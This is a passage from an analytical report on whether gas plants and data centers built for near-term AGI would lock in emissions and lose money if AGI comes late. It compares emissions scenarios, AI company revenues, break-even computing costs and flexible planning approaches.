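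Gas plants can be slow to build, as Project Jupiter shows. Its developer first applied to run turbines, but switched to fuel cells after the state received 7,155 public comments. The new design would cut nitrogen oxides, which cause smog, by about 92%, though it would still emit CO2. The pipeline then missed its August deadline, and the state's supreme court halted the air permit process. Holbrook and colleagues expect full power only in mid-2028. In Texas, Fermi's Project Matador had stalled because it had no tenant and so could not raise the money to build, according to Cleanview's *Data Center Developers Want to Build Their Own Power Plants*.

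### Fossil lock-in and committed emissions

Fossil lock-in is the continued use of fossil fuels because the plants, pipelines and contracts for them already exist. Before anyone builds a gas plant, solar power competes with the full cost of gas power, perhaps $70 per megawatt-hour. Once the plant is there, its owner will run it whenever electricity sells for more than the cost of fuel and upkeep, perhaps $30. Solar power at $50 is therefore cheaper than power from a new gas plant but too expensive to displace power from an existing one.

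Contracts strengthen the effect. Microsoft will have agreed to buy gas power from Chevron for 20 years, whatever happens to battery prices. A lawyer for the Sierra Club, an environmental group, also says in E&E News' *Power companies are still planning for climate regulation* that new gas plants are harder to challenge once a state commission has approved the utility plan that includes them.

Committed emissions are what existing equipment will emit if its owners run it as planned for the rest of its life. For a power plant,

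committed emissions = capacity × hours × share of capacity used × emissions per megawatt-hour × years.

An efficient 1 GW gas plant running at 80% of capacity generates about 7 million megawatt-hours a year. At 0.37 tonnes of CO2 per megawatt-hour, it emits 2.6 million tonnes a year, or 78 million over 30 years. Simpler turbines, which companies can get soonest, typically emit 0.48 tonnes per megawatt-hour. Generating the same electricity with them would emit 101 million tonnes over 30 years, 23 million more.

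Gas also leaks from wells and pipelines before it reaches the plant. It is mostly methane, which traps far more heat than CO2 but breaks down within a decade or so. A tonne of methane causes about as much warming as 30 tonnes of CO2 over 100 years, or about 83 tonnes over 20 years. Alvarez and colleagues (2018) estimated that the American gas industry leaks 2.3% of what it produces.

| Source of emissions, efficient 1 GW plant | Per year | Over 30 years |
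|---|---|---|
| CO2 from burning gas | 2.6 million tonnes | 78 million tonnes |
| Methane, 1% leakage, 100-year measure | 0.3 million tonnes of CO2 equivalent | 9 million |
| Methane, 2.3% leakage, 100-year measure | 0.7 million tonnes of CO2 equivalent | 20 million |
| Methane, 2.3% leakage, 20-year measure | 1.8 million tonnes of CO2 equivalent | 55 million |

Leakage may be worse in West Texas. Zhang and colleagues (2020) used satellite data to estimate a rate of 3.7% for the Permian Basin, the oil and gas field there. Over 20 years, leaks at that rate would warm the planet more than the plant's CO2. However, much of the basin's gas is a by-product of oil drilling, and oil companies would leak or burn off some of it anyway.

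### The same plant after a late arrival

Suppose this plant opens at the start of 2028 for an AGI that does not come. At the end of 2032 the data center's chips wear out and its owner does not replace them. By then the plant has emitted 13 million tonnes. The table compares what could happen over the remaining 25 years, leaving out methane and assuming that coal power emits 1 tonne per megawatt-hour:

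| From 2033 | Plant's CO2, 2028–2057 | CO2 avoided elsewhere | Net increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| It closes | 13 million tonnes | 0 | 13 million |
| It runs as backup, at 10% of capacity | 21 million | 0 | 21 million |
| It joins the grid at 60%, replacing coal for 10 years and clean power for 15 | 62 million | 53 million | 9 million |
| It joins the grid at 60%, replacing clean power throughout | 62 million | 0 | 62 million |
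| Its data center stays busy | 78 million | 0 | 78 million |

If AGI comes late and demand for the data center disappears, the plant could therefore emit less, but it emits just as much if ordinary AI customers keep the data center full.

If a gas plant built for AI supplies the grid instead, its effect on emissions is uncertain because the power it replaces depends on what other plants are nearby or planned. Near an old coal plant, it could reduce emissions more by replacing coal power than by closing. In a sunny region where developers are about to build solar farms, its cheap power could lead some of them to cancel their projects. It might also support wind and solar power by providing backup on windless nights.

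The owner of an off-grid plant may sell its engines, but they would emit CO2 elsewhere. The sale would add little to total emissions if the buyer would otherwise have bought new engines. Some companies plan to run gas generators only until they get a grid connection and then keep them as backup, as xAI did at Colossus 1. This could cut emissions even if AGI came on time.

### What happened to the gas plants of 2000

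The roughly 200 GW of gas plants that American companies built between 2000 and 2004 followed the third row of the table fairly closely. In 2005 combined-cycle plants ran at only about 35% of capacity, and Calpine, one of the largest builders, went bankrupt. Shale drilling then brought the average price of gas down from almost $9 per million British thermal units in 2005 to under $3 in 2015, and by then the plants were running at about 56% of capacity.

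Much of the extra gas power replaced coal. American coal plants generated about a third less electricity in 2015 than in 2005, and the power industry's CO2 emissions fell by about a fifth. Wind power and flat demand helped, but the switch from coal would have taken longer if the gas plants had not already been built. Many of those plants still run, a quarter of a century after companies built them for a boom that ended in 2001.

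A surplus of gas plants in the 2030s would probably do less good than the one built around 2000. Coal supplied half of America's electricity in 2005 and supplies about a sixth now, so new gas plants have much less of it to replace. Solar power, which was negligible in 2005, is now often the cheapest new source of electricity. The plants of 2000 were also mostly efficient and connected to the grid, while many AI plants are inefficient and off the grid.

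### Coal plants kept open

Expected AI demand also affects old plants. Omaha's public utility postponed the end of coal burning at one plant from 2023 to 2026 while Google and Meta data centers were adding demand nearby. The federal government has used an emergency power in section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act to keep plants open past their closing dates. It justifies this partly by the expected growth of data centers.

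One such order covers Colorado and parts of Wyoming, Nebraska and South Dakota. Public Interest Organizations (2026), a coalition that includes the Sierra Club, argues that there is no emergency because utilities are replacing the retiring plants with solar, wind, batteries and new gas. The consulting firm Grid Strategies estimated that keeping fossil fuel plants open this way could cost consumers $3 billion a year, and nearly $6 billion by 2028, according to Spilman Law's *Extending the Lives of Fossil Fuel Power Plants*.

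A 1 GW coal plant running at half its capacity emits about 4.4 million tonnes of CO2 a year. Five extra years add 22 million tonnes, more than a quarter of what the efficient gas plant emits in 30 years. But the coal plant is easier to close, because the federal orders last at most 90 days at a time and the government could stop renewing them if AI demand came late. The new gas plant would still have decades left to run. Keeping the coal plant open for two years while watching the forecasts could therefore do less damage than immediately replacing it with gas for AI, provided the coal plant did close afterwards.

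### Whether AI will repay the emissions

In October 2024 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, told a conference in Washington that the world would miss its climate goals anyway, and that he would rather bet on AI solving the problem than hold AI back. Advanced AI might, for instance, design better batteries or make fusion power practical.

The world emits about 38 billion tonnes of CO2 a year from energy, and the 318 million tonnes from BloombergNEF's list are 0.8% of that. An AI that sped up clean technology even slightly could plausibly offset them.

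But a delay changes the sum. Suppose all 126 GW opens in 2028 and runs for 30 years. Suppose also that the savings begin five years after AGI arrives, because people still have to build the factories and power plants it designs. The last two columns show when the savings would catch up with the emissions:

| AGI arrives | Emitted before savings begin | Repaid by, if AI saves 1 billion tonnes a year | Repaid by, if it saves 400 million |
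|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 1.6 billion tonnes | 2035 | 2052 |
| 2033 | 3.2 billion tonnes | 2042 | 2061 |
| 2045 | 7.0 billion tonnes | 2059 | 2073 |

Even a late AGI could offset the gas plants' emissions if it helped avoid enough CO2. But the planet would be warmer in the meantime, and avoiding CO2 in 2059 would not undo earlier damage, such as from a flood in 2045.

A bigger problem with Schmidt's argument is that it credits the gas plants with all the emissions AI saves, although AI would probably arrive without them, only later. If gas brings AGI forward by two years and AGI saves 1 billion tonnes a year, the plants save 2 billion tonnes but emit 9.5 billion over 30 years. If AGI is late because researchers lack an idea rather than electricity, the plants may save nothing. The case for the plants is much stronger if companies switch from gas to clean power after five years, because the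 plants would then emit only 1.6 billion tonnes.

AI already saves some energy. Google reported in 2016 that a DeepMind system had cut the energy used to cool its data centers by up to 40%. The IEA estimated in 2025 that wide adoption of existing AI applications could cut emissions by about 1.4 billion tonnes in 2035, several times what it expected data centers to emit. *Green and intelligent* (Stern and colleagues, 2025) estimated that AI in power, food and road transport could cut emissions by 3.2 billion to 5.4 billion tonnes a year by 2035. This higher estimate relies on AI persuading people to change what they eat and drive, so the IEA's is safer.

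Both are estimates of what AI could do, and the IEA warned that companies were not adopting these applications fast enough to reach its figure. Many of the savings come from software that runs factories, buildings and power grids more efficiently. This software needs neither AGI nor a 5 GW campus, so its savings are a poor reason to build gas plants for AGI.

### Cleaner power on the same schedule

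The costs below are the investment bank Lazard's 2025 estimates for new American plants without subsidies:

| Source | Time to build | Cost per megawatt-hour |
|---|---|---|
| Efficient gas | Turbine deliveries from 2031 for new reservations | $48–109 |
| Solar with four-hour batteries | 1–2 years | $50–131 |
| Geothermal | About 3 years planned for Fervo's first large plant, in Utah | $66–109 |
| New nuclear | 10 years or more | $141–220 |

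Nuclear power is steady and clean, but new reactors take far too long to build to be ready by 2028. The two newest American reactors, at Vogtle in Georgia, cost about $35 billion and opened seven years late. Restarting a closed reactor is faster, but the United States has very few of them. Geothermal power is also steady, and the new kind Fervo is developing could work in many more places, but the industry has not yet built it at gigawatt scale.

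Only solar with batteries can compete with gas on speed, but four hours of storage will not power a data center through the night. *Fast, scalable, clean, and cheap enough* (Baranko, Campbell and colleagues, 2024) presents designs for off-grid sites with more panels and batteries, plus gas generators for cloudy weeks. Power from a site that got 90% of its energy from the sun would cost $109 per megawatt-hour, compared with $86 for gas turbines alone. For the example plant, the difference is about $160 million a year, or roughly 1.5% of a 1 GW data center's revenue. The solar site would emit about 3 million tonnes less CO2 a year than simple turbines, at an added cost of $53 per tonne avoided.

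Land and reliability are harder limits. Such a site would need about 3 GW of panels on some 17,000 acres, while Amazon has 8,000 acres for a plant five times as large. Crusoe and Redwood Materials run a small data center in Nevada on 12 MW of solar panels and used car batteries, with the grid as backup. It was available 99.2% of the time over seven months, which would mean about 70 hours of interruptions a year, compared with an average of about six for the American grid. Holbrook and colleagues add that solar panels and batteries supply too little current in a short circuit to trip ordinary breakers reliably, so an off-grid site needs extra machinery.

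A company can also stay on the grid and buy certificates for as much clean energy as it uses in a year. *Certificates without Electrons?* (Golden, Balasubramanian and Balasubramanian, 2026) tested whether this works by comparing areas near AI data centers with similar areas elsewhere, before and after companies released new models. Fossil fuel plants near the data centers generated hundreds of gigawatt-hours more. The study's dates are approximate because companies rarely publish when and where they train a model. A company can buy certificates for solar power generated at noon and still rely on fossil fuel plants at midnight. The paper's theoretical model suggests that clean power and storage built beside the data center would do much more than certificates.

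Solar and batteries are also better suited than gas to uncertainty about when AGI will arrive. If AGI comes late and the data center closes, its solar panels can supply the grid without further emissions once they are connected.

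## Whether ordinary AI demand can pay for the buildout

A delay in AGI would do much less financial damage if customers of existing AI paid for the data centers in the meantime. The chips would earn back their cost before they aged, and AI companies could keep up their contract payments.

### What counts as ordinary demand

Ordinary AI demand is paid use of AI systems that fall short of transformative AI. These systems can still be very capable, and revenue from them could become very large. For example, a software company might pay for a coding agent that finishes in an hour what takes a skilled engineer a day. That is ordinary demand as long as the economy grows about as fast as it did before. If such agents took over most office work and the economy grew several times faster, the same payments would no longer count as ordinary demand.

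Some uses of computing are harder to classify. When Anthropic trains its next model, no customer has bought it yet, so training counts here as a cost, not demand. Google's AI search summaries are free but can bring in advertising revenue, which outsiders cannot separate from the rest of Google's sales. A startup that buys AI with venture capital is a paying customer today, but it might stop buying if AGI were late and its investors lost patience.

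### What each gigawatt has to earn

Amodei puts the price of computing at roughly $10 billion to $15 billion per gigawatt per year. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis gave the same range in an August interview, which the venture capitalist Tunguz (2026) quotes in *Revenue per Megawatt & The AI Model Factory*. Epoch AI's $8.5 billion estimate is lower partly because it describes a hyperscaler that owns its data center, while an AI company that rents also pays for its supplier's profit.

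*Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) estimates that a 1 GW campus costs about $41 billion to build, two-thirds of it for computing equipment. If that equipment lasts five years, everything else lasts 20 and investors require a 7% return, the campus costs about $8.7 billion a year, including electricity. This is close to Epoch AI's estimate of an owner's yearly cost.

An AI company's revenue also has to cover staff, marketing and other costs. The revenue it needs to break even is

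*R* = *cG*/(1 − *o*),

where *G* is its capacity in gigawatts, *c* the yearly cost per gigawatt and *o* the share of revenue that goes to costs other than computing.

Anthropic's third quarter of 2026 gives a rough value for *o*. Revenue was $17.0 billion, and Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts spending on computing at nearly $10 billion, or 59% of that. The company's adjusted operating margin was 15%, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. Other costs therefore took about 26%. (The adjusted figure leaves out pay in shares and a $2 billion charge for matching employees' donations, so the full share is higher.)

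| Capacity | Computing cost per year | Revenue needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 15 GW | $150–225 billion | $200–300 billion |
| 50 GW | $500–750 billion | $680 billion–$1.0 trillion |
| 100 GW | $1.0–1.5 trillion | $1.4–2.0 trillion |

Amodei expected the industry to build at most 15 gigawatts in 2026, and Anthropic wanted at least 50 gigawatts for American AI by 2028.

Using more of the computing for training does not change these totals, because the company pays for a gigawatt however it uses it. But it leaves less capacity to earn the money. If *t* is the share of computing used for training and *u* the share of the rest that customers keep busy, each busy gigawatt has to bring in

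*r* = *c*/((1 − *o*)(1 − *t*)*u*).

The next table uses a cost of $12.5 billion per gigawatt. Gross margin here means the share of revenue left after paying for the computing used to serve customers.

| Case | Training share | Utilization | Revenue needed per busy gigawatt | Gross margin needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | 50% | 80% | $42 billion | 70% |
| Less training | 30% | 80% | $30 billion | 59% |
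| More training | 70% | 80% | $70 billion | 82% |
| Fewer customers | 50% | 60% | $56 billion | 78% |
| Base case with a 15% profit | 50% | 80% | $53 billion | 76% |

Dylan Patel said Anthropic's revenue had reached as much as $50 billion per gigawatt. That is enough for the base case, but not if utilization falls to 60%. The research firm PitchBook (2026) estimated Anthropic's gross margin in the second quarter at about 44%, too low for any row of the table. Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing suggests a higher margin. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that the company took in $11.6 billion that quarter and spent $5.6 billion on computing, which left more than half its revenue.

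If AGI were late, a company could save money by training less. In Amodei's example, a company uses 50% of its computing for training. He told Patel that raising this to 70% would gain little because results improve only with the logarithm of computing. But a company that cut training on its own would soon be selling a worse model than its competitors. Cutting back would be less risky if disappointed investors forced all the leading companies to do it together.

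### What AI companies earn

AI companies usually report annualized revenue, which scales a recent period's sales to a full year. Anthropic's rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $47 billion in May 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026). By the end of October it was about $81 billion, according to a company filing cited in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026).

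Anthropic's quarterly sales, which are firmer numbers, rose from $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $17.0 billion a year later. Growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter of 2026 to 47% in the third, and Anthropic warned investors that it might slow sharply, according to *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion Run* (Ehsan, 2026).

Much of the growth came from existing customers. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900%. This measure normally compares what the same customers spend now with what they spent a year earlier, so the average customer's spending had grown about ninefold. About 250 customers had each spent at least $10 million in the past year.

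OpenAI's annualized revenue passed $25 billion in February and reached about $50 billion by the end of September. Two months later it was still about $50 billion, roughly 20% below the company's target, according to *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI says that its annualized revenue from businesses doubled in the third quarter and that its advertising sales are growing fast.

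Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, reports that OpenAI had an operating loss of $13.5 billion in one quarter, spending more than $2 for every dollar it took in. He also explains that OpenAI's annualized revenue figure combines subscription income with a projection of how much customers will use its products. OpenAI and Anthropic count sales through cloud partners differently, which makes OpenAI look smaller relative to Anthropic than it is.

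The combined revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI is better evidence of demand than either company's alone, because one can gain when the other slows. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, linked Anthropic's slower third quarter to customers' dislike of some of its models and to a strong release from OpenAI. In the autumn Anthropic grew quickly again, while OpenAI's sales stalled after its new model disappointed some users. Their combined revenue rose almost fourfold, from about $34 billion in early 2026 to $131 billion.

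Anthropic's revenue already covers its computing, including training, and most of its other costs. OpenAI is further from breaking even. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* estimates that OpenAI had about 1.9 GW at the end of 2025, so its annualized revenue in February was about $13 billion per gigawatt, roughly what a gigawatt costs per year. Epoch AI also reports that OpenAI committed to spend about $50 billion on computing in 2026, which would use up all of its current annualized revenue.

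### Counting each dollar once

Suppose a law firm pays $100 to a startup that sells legal software. The startup pays Anthropic $60 for the model, and Anthropic pays Google $35 for computing. If all three sellers report their sales as AI revenue, the total is $195, although the law firm spent only $100. Catalyst's *Follow the Money* avoids this double counting by separating the companies that customers pay for AI from the cloud companies that supply the computing.

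Tunguz reports that cloud sales grew 37% in a year at Amazon, 43% at Microsoft and 82% at Google. But some of that growth comes from OpenAI and Anthropic, which spend money from their own customers and investors. Their commitments are also part of the cloud companies' order backlogs, the signed contracts they have yet to fulfill. Longterm Wiki's *Financial Stability Risks from AI Capital Expenditure* put the three cloud companies' backlogs at $718 billion early in 2026, a total that includes ordinary cloud services as well as AI. A promise by OpenAI to buy computing is better evidence of OpenAI's plans than of its customers' demand.

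Counting startups' sales causes a similar problem. The investment firm Activant Capital reports that a new wave of AI startups increased their annualized revenue from $5 billion to $47 billion in a year. Startups that build on someone else's model pay part of their revenue to the model's provider, so adding the $47 billion to the $131 billion would count some of the money twice.

Comparing the $131 billion with the cost of all the world's AI chips would also be wrong, because the leading laboratories do not use most of those chips, according to Epoch AI. Google and Meta use many of them to select advertisements, rank posts and answer searches. Longterm Wiki credits AI with more than $60 billion of the two companies' advertising revenue, but notes that the underlying business existed before AI. Nobody outside the companies knows how much they would lose if they switched those chips off.

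### Signs of a shortage

AI companies measure use in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* compares how many tokens the world's newest Nvidia chips could produce with how many tokens people might want. Epoch AI modeled a large open model, Kimi K2.6, running on those chips and adjusted the result to match 111 real test runs. It estimated that the chips could write between 500 million and 20 billion tokens a second at the end of 2025. The range is wide mainly because some requests need far more computing than others. An agent may read 128,000 tokens of code to write 1,000, which takes far more computing than answering a short question.

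The researchers estimated demand from heavy users. Some Apple engineers may reportedly spend up to $300 a day on tokens, and Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in a month. If every programmer who uses AI daily used it that heavily, AI would have to write 200 million to 4 billion tokens a second for them. The chips could supply that for short requests but would have difficulty with the long ones that agents make.

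Capacity was growing 3.4-fold a year, while the number of tokens processed by Google and by the industry as a whole was growing about tenfold. If both trends continued, demand would roughly triple each year relative to supply. But token counts combine small models with large ones that use more computing per token, so demand for computing has probably grown more slowly than the number of tokens.

AI companies also act as if they are short of computing. Anthropic has cut customers' quotas at busy hours and encouraged them to work at quieter times. In the third quarter it spent $5.0 billion on short-term computing, which costs much more than computing bought under its long contracts. It is unlikely to have paid that much for capacity it could not use. Chip rental prices were also high for most of the year, though they fell in November.

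### Signs of weak demand

Prices are falling. Nolan reports that new model versions and contract discounts reduced Anthropic's third-quarter revenue by about $600 million. Tunguz describes a competing model, GLM-5.3-Flash, that matches Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on one intelligence index at 90% to 97% lower cost. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) points out that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time, while Anthropic has to keep paying for its computing.

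Investors also subsidize some AI use. OpenAI operates at a loss, offering more computing than its customers pay for, and many startups buy tokens with venture capital. Data center owners depend on a few tenants, since OpenAI and Anthropic account for 89% of the signed computing contracts that AIStockWire counted.

A shortage shows only that people want more AI at today's prices than the chips can supply. If those prices are below cost, raising them could end the shortage. This is a serious possibility at OpenAI. Anthropic's shortage is stronger evidence that demand can pay for computing, because its customers were already paying considerably more than the computing cost when it ran short.

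### What cheaper AI does to total demand

More efficient chips and models reduce the computing needed for each task, but they also make each task cheaper, so people buy more of them. If the added demand outweighs the savings, total computing use rises. Economists call this the Jevons paradox, after the nineteenth-century economist who argued that better steam engines would increase Britain's use of coal. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) applied the term to AI in April, because computing costs were plummeting while total spending kept rising.

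Suppose efficiency improves by a factor *e*, so that a task needs 1/*e* as much computing, and competition lowers the price by the same factor. If the number of tasks people buy is multiplied by *e*^*ε*, total computing is multiplied by

*e*^(*ε* − 1).

The exponent *ε* is the price elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly purchases respond to price. Total computing grows only if *ε* is greater than 1. For example, if efficiency quadruples and *ε* is 1.5, people buy eight times as many tasks and computing doubles. If *ε* is 0.5, they buy twice as many tasks and computing halves. Revenue changes by the same factor as computing, because the price per task and the computing per task fall together.

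Better models and new uses also increase demand at any given price. If they multiply it by *g*, total computing is multiplied by *g* × *e*^(*ε* − 1), so it rises whenever

*g* > *e*^(1 − *ε*).

If efficiency improves fourfold and *ε* is 0.5, demand at a constant price has to more than double in the same period.

Anthropic's third quarter fits this pattern but is not enough to estimate *ε*. Lower prices cost the company about 5% of the previous quarter's revenue, yet total revenue rose by $5.4 billion. Cheaper tokens might have caused much of the extra use, or customers might have found more work for the models. The difference matters if AGI is late, because slower progress in AI capabilities would reduce *g* while chips and software could keep getting more efficient. Demand for computing would then depend much more on how people respond to low prices, which nobody has measured well.

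### How fast customers can adopt AI

Amodei expects AI adoption to be faster than that of any earlier technology, but not instant. He told Patel that startups begin using a new coding tool many months before a large food company does. The large company's lawyers have to approve the tool, its security staff have to check it, and someone has to give thousands of employees access.

Patel calls slow adoption an excuse for AI that is not good enough. An AI can read all of a company's internal messages in minutes, and a company that likes one copy can add a thousand more without risking a bad hire. Companies hire people all the time despite the trouble, so he thinks they would adopt a truly humanlike AI quickly.

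Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan take a third position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They consider AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but think that changes in people and organizations will determine how fast its effects arrive. They also see a growing gap between AI's abilities on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended tasks.

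Programming supports parts of all three views. It has many tasks whose results can be checked, and AI use spread quickly among developers, but a survey Epoch AI cites found that only about 47% of them used AI every day in mid-2025. If Kapoor and his colleagues are right, companies have years of work left in putting today's AI to use, so demand could keep growing even if AGI were late. But demand would grow only as fast as companies reorganize, which may be too slow for a campus planned around the release of a better model.

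### Can existing AI fill the data centers?

People who think existing AI can fill the planned capacity point to the shortage of computing power. Activant Capital cites cloud companies that describe themselves as "compute starved", and argues that Google and Meta earn more almost as soon as they deploy AI. On this view, demand has exceeded supply for so long that the danger is building too little.

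Skeptics argue that AI revenue is too small to justify the spending. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus cites estimates of revenue in the tens of billions of dollars, or the low hundreds of billions at best, against trillions in capital spending. This comparison exaggerates the problem, because data centers can earn money for years after they are built. *This Obviously is an AI Bubble. The Math Says So*, by Anomaly Investments, uses annual figures instead. It cites a J.P. Morgan estimate that the industry needs $650 billion in new annual revenue to earn a 10% return, and a Bain estimate that it needs $2 trillion a year by 2030.

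These figures are close to those in the break-even model, in which $650 billion would pay for 32 to 48 GW and $2 trillion for about 100 to 150 GW. The two sides could therefore agree on the cost of a gigawatt, but they disagree about how fast revenue will grow. Some of the skeptics' revenue figures are already out of date. Anomaly Investments put all AI revenue at $50 billion to $150 billion, but the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic alone is now approaching the top of that range.

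### Capacity already running

Ordinary demand can keep almost all of today's AI data centers busy. The world had about 30 GW of AI data center capacity at the end of 2025, and Amodei expected the industry to build another 10 to 15 GW in 2026, which would bring the total to 40 to 45 GW. Customers used nearly all of the available capacity for most of the year, and owners would keep the chips running even if prices fell sharply.

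It is less clear whether all these data centers will earn back their cost. Anthropic's computing earns back its cost, and OpenAI's probably comes close if its other expenses are left out. Google, Meta and others use a larger share themselves, and whether that share pays off depends on how much advertising and software revenue it brings in, which they do not report separately. Those companies are profitable enough to afford a mistake, but their profits do not show that the chips were a good investment.

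### Capacity under construction

Amodei expected the industry to add 30 to 40 GW of capacity in 2027. Most of it is probably under construction now, and paying for it would take roughly $400 billion to $800 billion of additional revenue a year. If OpenAI, Anthropic and similar companies rented half of that capacity, their annual revenue would have to rise from $131 billion to between $330 billion and $540 billion.

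If Anthropic keeps growing by 47% a quarter for a year and OpenAI does not grow at all, together they would reach about $430 billion, near the middle of that range. If Anthropic grew by 37% a quarter, they would only just reach the bottom of the range. If its growth slowed to 20% a quarter, they would need almost seven quarters instead of four to reach the bottom.

Ordinary AI demand can probably pay for much of the capacity built for near-term AGI, but perhaps nine months or more later than planned. The delay would be most dangerous for AI companies and cloud firms with large fixed payments, especially if prices fell faster than use rose.

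### Proposals for 100 GW or more

Today's revenue comes nowhere near paying for 100 GW of additional capacity. It would need $1.4 trillion to $2.0 trillion a year, ten to fifteen times what OpenAI and Anthropic earn now. The required growth depends on the deadline:

| Year in which revenue must cover 100 GW | Growth needed per year from $131 billion |
|---|---|
| 2028 | 220–290% |
| 2030 | 80–100% |
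| 2035 | 30–36% |

Anthropic has grown faster than the rate in the first row, but a whole industry is much less likely to do so. PitchBook calculated that Anthropic's earlier valuation of $965 billion required revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030. Under the break-even model, that revenue would pay for 17 to 33 GW. The growth rate in the last row is lower than that of the big cloud businesses today, but it would have to continue for nine years.

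Amodei's own forecast shows how much the fastest plans depend on transformative AI. In the slow case he described to Patel, AI revenue would reach the low hundreds of billions of dollars by 2028, and AI as capable as a "country of geniuses" would then raise it to trillions by 2030. Revenue of $300 billion would pay for only 15 to 22 GW, but he thought the industry might build 100 GW in 2028 alone. If that AI came five years late, most of the capacity would have no obvious way to pay for itself.

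Van Nieuwerburgh expects even more American construction, with projects totaling 183 GW complete by 2032, another 118 GW later, and about $10.3 trillion invested between 2025 and 2032. That investment would be 3.6% of national output a year, a larger share than the canal, railroad or highway booms took. The projects finished by 2032 would need about $2.5 trillion to $3.7 trillion of revenue a year, some of which could come from customers abroad.

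Cahn's claim that nothing short of AGI would justify 100 GW is therefore about right for 2028 and too strong for 2035. If customers paid AI companies a third of what AI saved them, 100 GW would break even once AI saved 8% to 12% of the world's roughly $50 trillion in yearly wages. Reaching that level over ten years would add about one percentage point a year to productivity growth, similar to the American boom between 1995 and 2004. AI would not have to be AGI to do this, though it would be one of the most valuable products ever sold.

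## Ways to build that cost less if AGI comes late

Companies and governments can start with the slow, cheap parts of a project and leave the expensive parts until they know more about demand, rather than building everything for 2028 or building nothing.

### What waiting is worth

Option value is the value of being able to wait for information before making an irreversible investment. Suppose a power plant costs $3 billion, and there are even odds that AI demand comes. The plant will be worth $5 billion if it does and $1 billion if it doesn't. A company that builds now gets a plant worth $3 billion on average, so its expected gain is zero.

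Now suppose the company can spend an extra $0.3 billion on a site, permits and a grid connection, and then wait. If the demand appears, the company builds the plant. Opening late costs it $0.5 billion in lost business, so it gains 5 − 3 − 0.5 = $1.5 billion. If the demand doesn't appear, it builds nothing. Ignoring interest, its average gain is

0.5 × 1.5 − 0.3 = $0.45 billion.

If *L* is the cost of waiting in billions of dollars, the average gain is 0.5 × (2 − *L*) − 0.3. This is negative when *L* is above 1.4, and the company should then build now. People who believe in early AGI usually expect waiting to cost more than that. A 1 GW data center brings in $10 billion to $12 billion a year, so it takes in $1.4 billion in less than two months. A utility would lose much less by waiting, so it could disagree with an AI company about the same plant even if both expected AGI in the same year.

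The odds matter too. The earlier rule, *p* > *C*/(*C* + *L*), left out the chance to wait. If *K* is the price of keeping the option open, building now is best when

*p* > (*C* − *K*)/(*C* + *L*).

Here the loss on an unneeded plant, *C*, is $2 billion. With *L* at $0.5 billion, the company should build now only if the chance of demand is above 68%. Between 20% and 68%, it should buy the site and permits and wait to build. Below 20%, even the site and permits aren't worth buying.

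### Why private power companies may hold back

A company deciding whether to build also has to consider how its new plant would affect prices. *AI for AI* (Crosier, Onghai and Sircar, 2026) models an investor that owns all the power plants on a grid like the one in Texas. Ordinary demand starts at 55 GW and grows 3% a year. Demand from data centers starts at 8 GW and grows by an average of 6 GW a year, as about 26 new ones open each year at random times. The price of electricity starts at $30 per megawatt-hour and adjusts until demand equals supply.

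The owner chooses *λ*, the rate at which it completes new 100 MW plants. Working faster costs more. With the cost set at *λ*²/2, the best rate is

*λ* = *V*(*S* + 100 MW) − *V*(*S*),

or zero if that is negative. *S* is the existing capacity and *V* is what the owner can expect to earn, after building costs, in the rest of a six-year period.

At the start, the owner sells 63 GW at $30 per megawatt-hour. Under the model's demand curves, a new 1 GW plant would lower the price by about 66 cents. The plant would earn about $29,000 an hour, but the existing plants would earn about $42,000 an hour less, so the owner would lose money by building it.

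As capacity grows, the owner's investment falls toward zero even though data centers keep arriving. Electricity prices rise from $30 to $46–49 over six years. When Crosier and colleagues instead assumed that plants would open at roughly the pace of the past decade, the average price in 2031 was about $33.

The model probably underestimates how much companies would build. A competitor that owned no other plants would build one to earn the $29,000 an hour. The model also leaves out everything a plant earns after the sixth year, which makes late investments look worthless. New data centers keep arriving throughout, so the model doesn't cover the case where AGI comes late. But the mechanism is real, and if AI demand disappointed, private owners' caution would leave a smaller surplus. Regulated utilities have the opposite incentive because they profit from building.

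### Planning for high and low demand

RMI's *Planning for Uncertain Data Center Demand* (August 2026) examines what a utility should build when it doesn't know how many data centers will come. RMI, a nonprofit that promotes clean energy, modeled a mid-sized utility in the Midwest. Under one plan, the utility builds enough efficient gas plants for all the data centers it might get. Under the other, it relies on the cheapest mix of gas, solar, batteries and customers who agree to use less power at busy times, as calculated by a computer model.

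The gas plan costs an average household $28 a year more than the mixed plan if all the data centers arrive, and $52 more if only some do. Such a shortfall adds $118 a year to what the household pays under the gas plan and $94 under the mixed plan. These figures assume that all customers share the cost of new plants.

A correct forecast would save even more, about $101 per household. The utility can't know in advance which forecast is correct, but it can start by building what it would need anyway. In the model, with or without all the data centers, it builds at least 4,341 MW of solar, 696 MW of gas and 327 MW of ordinary batteries by 2030. RMI calls these "least-regrets" investments.

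EPRI, the American power industry's research institute, reaches a similar conclusion in *Long-Term Electric System Planning Under Load Uncertainty*. It found that plans designed to change as demand becomes clearer tend to include more kinds of power plant and to add solar and short-duration batteries earlier. RMI did not estimate the cost of building too little, so its figures can't show that a cautious plan is best if AGI comes early.

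### Flexible connections

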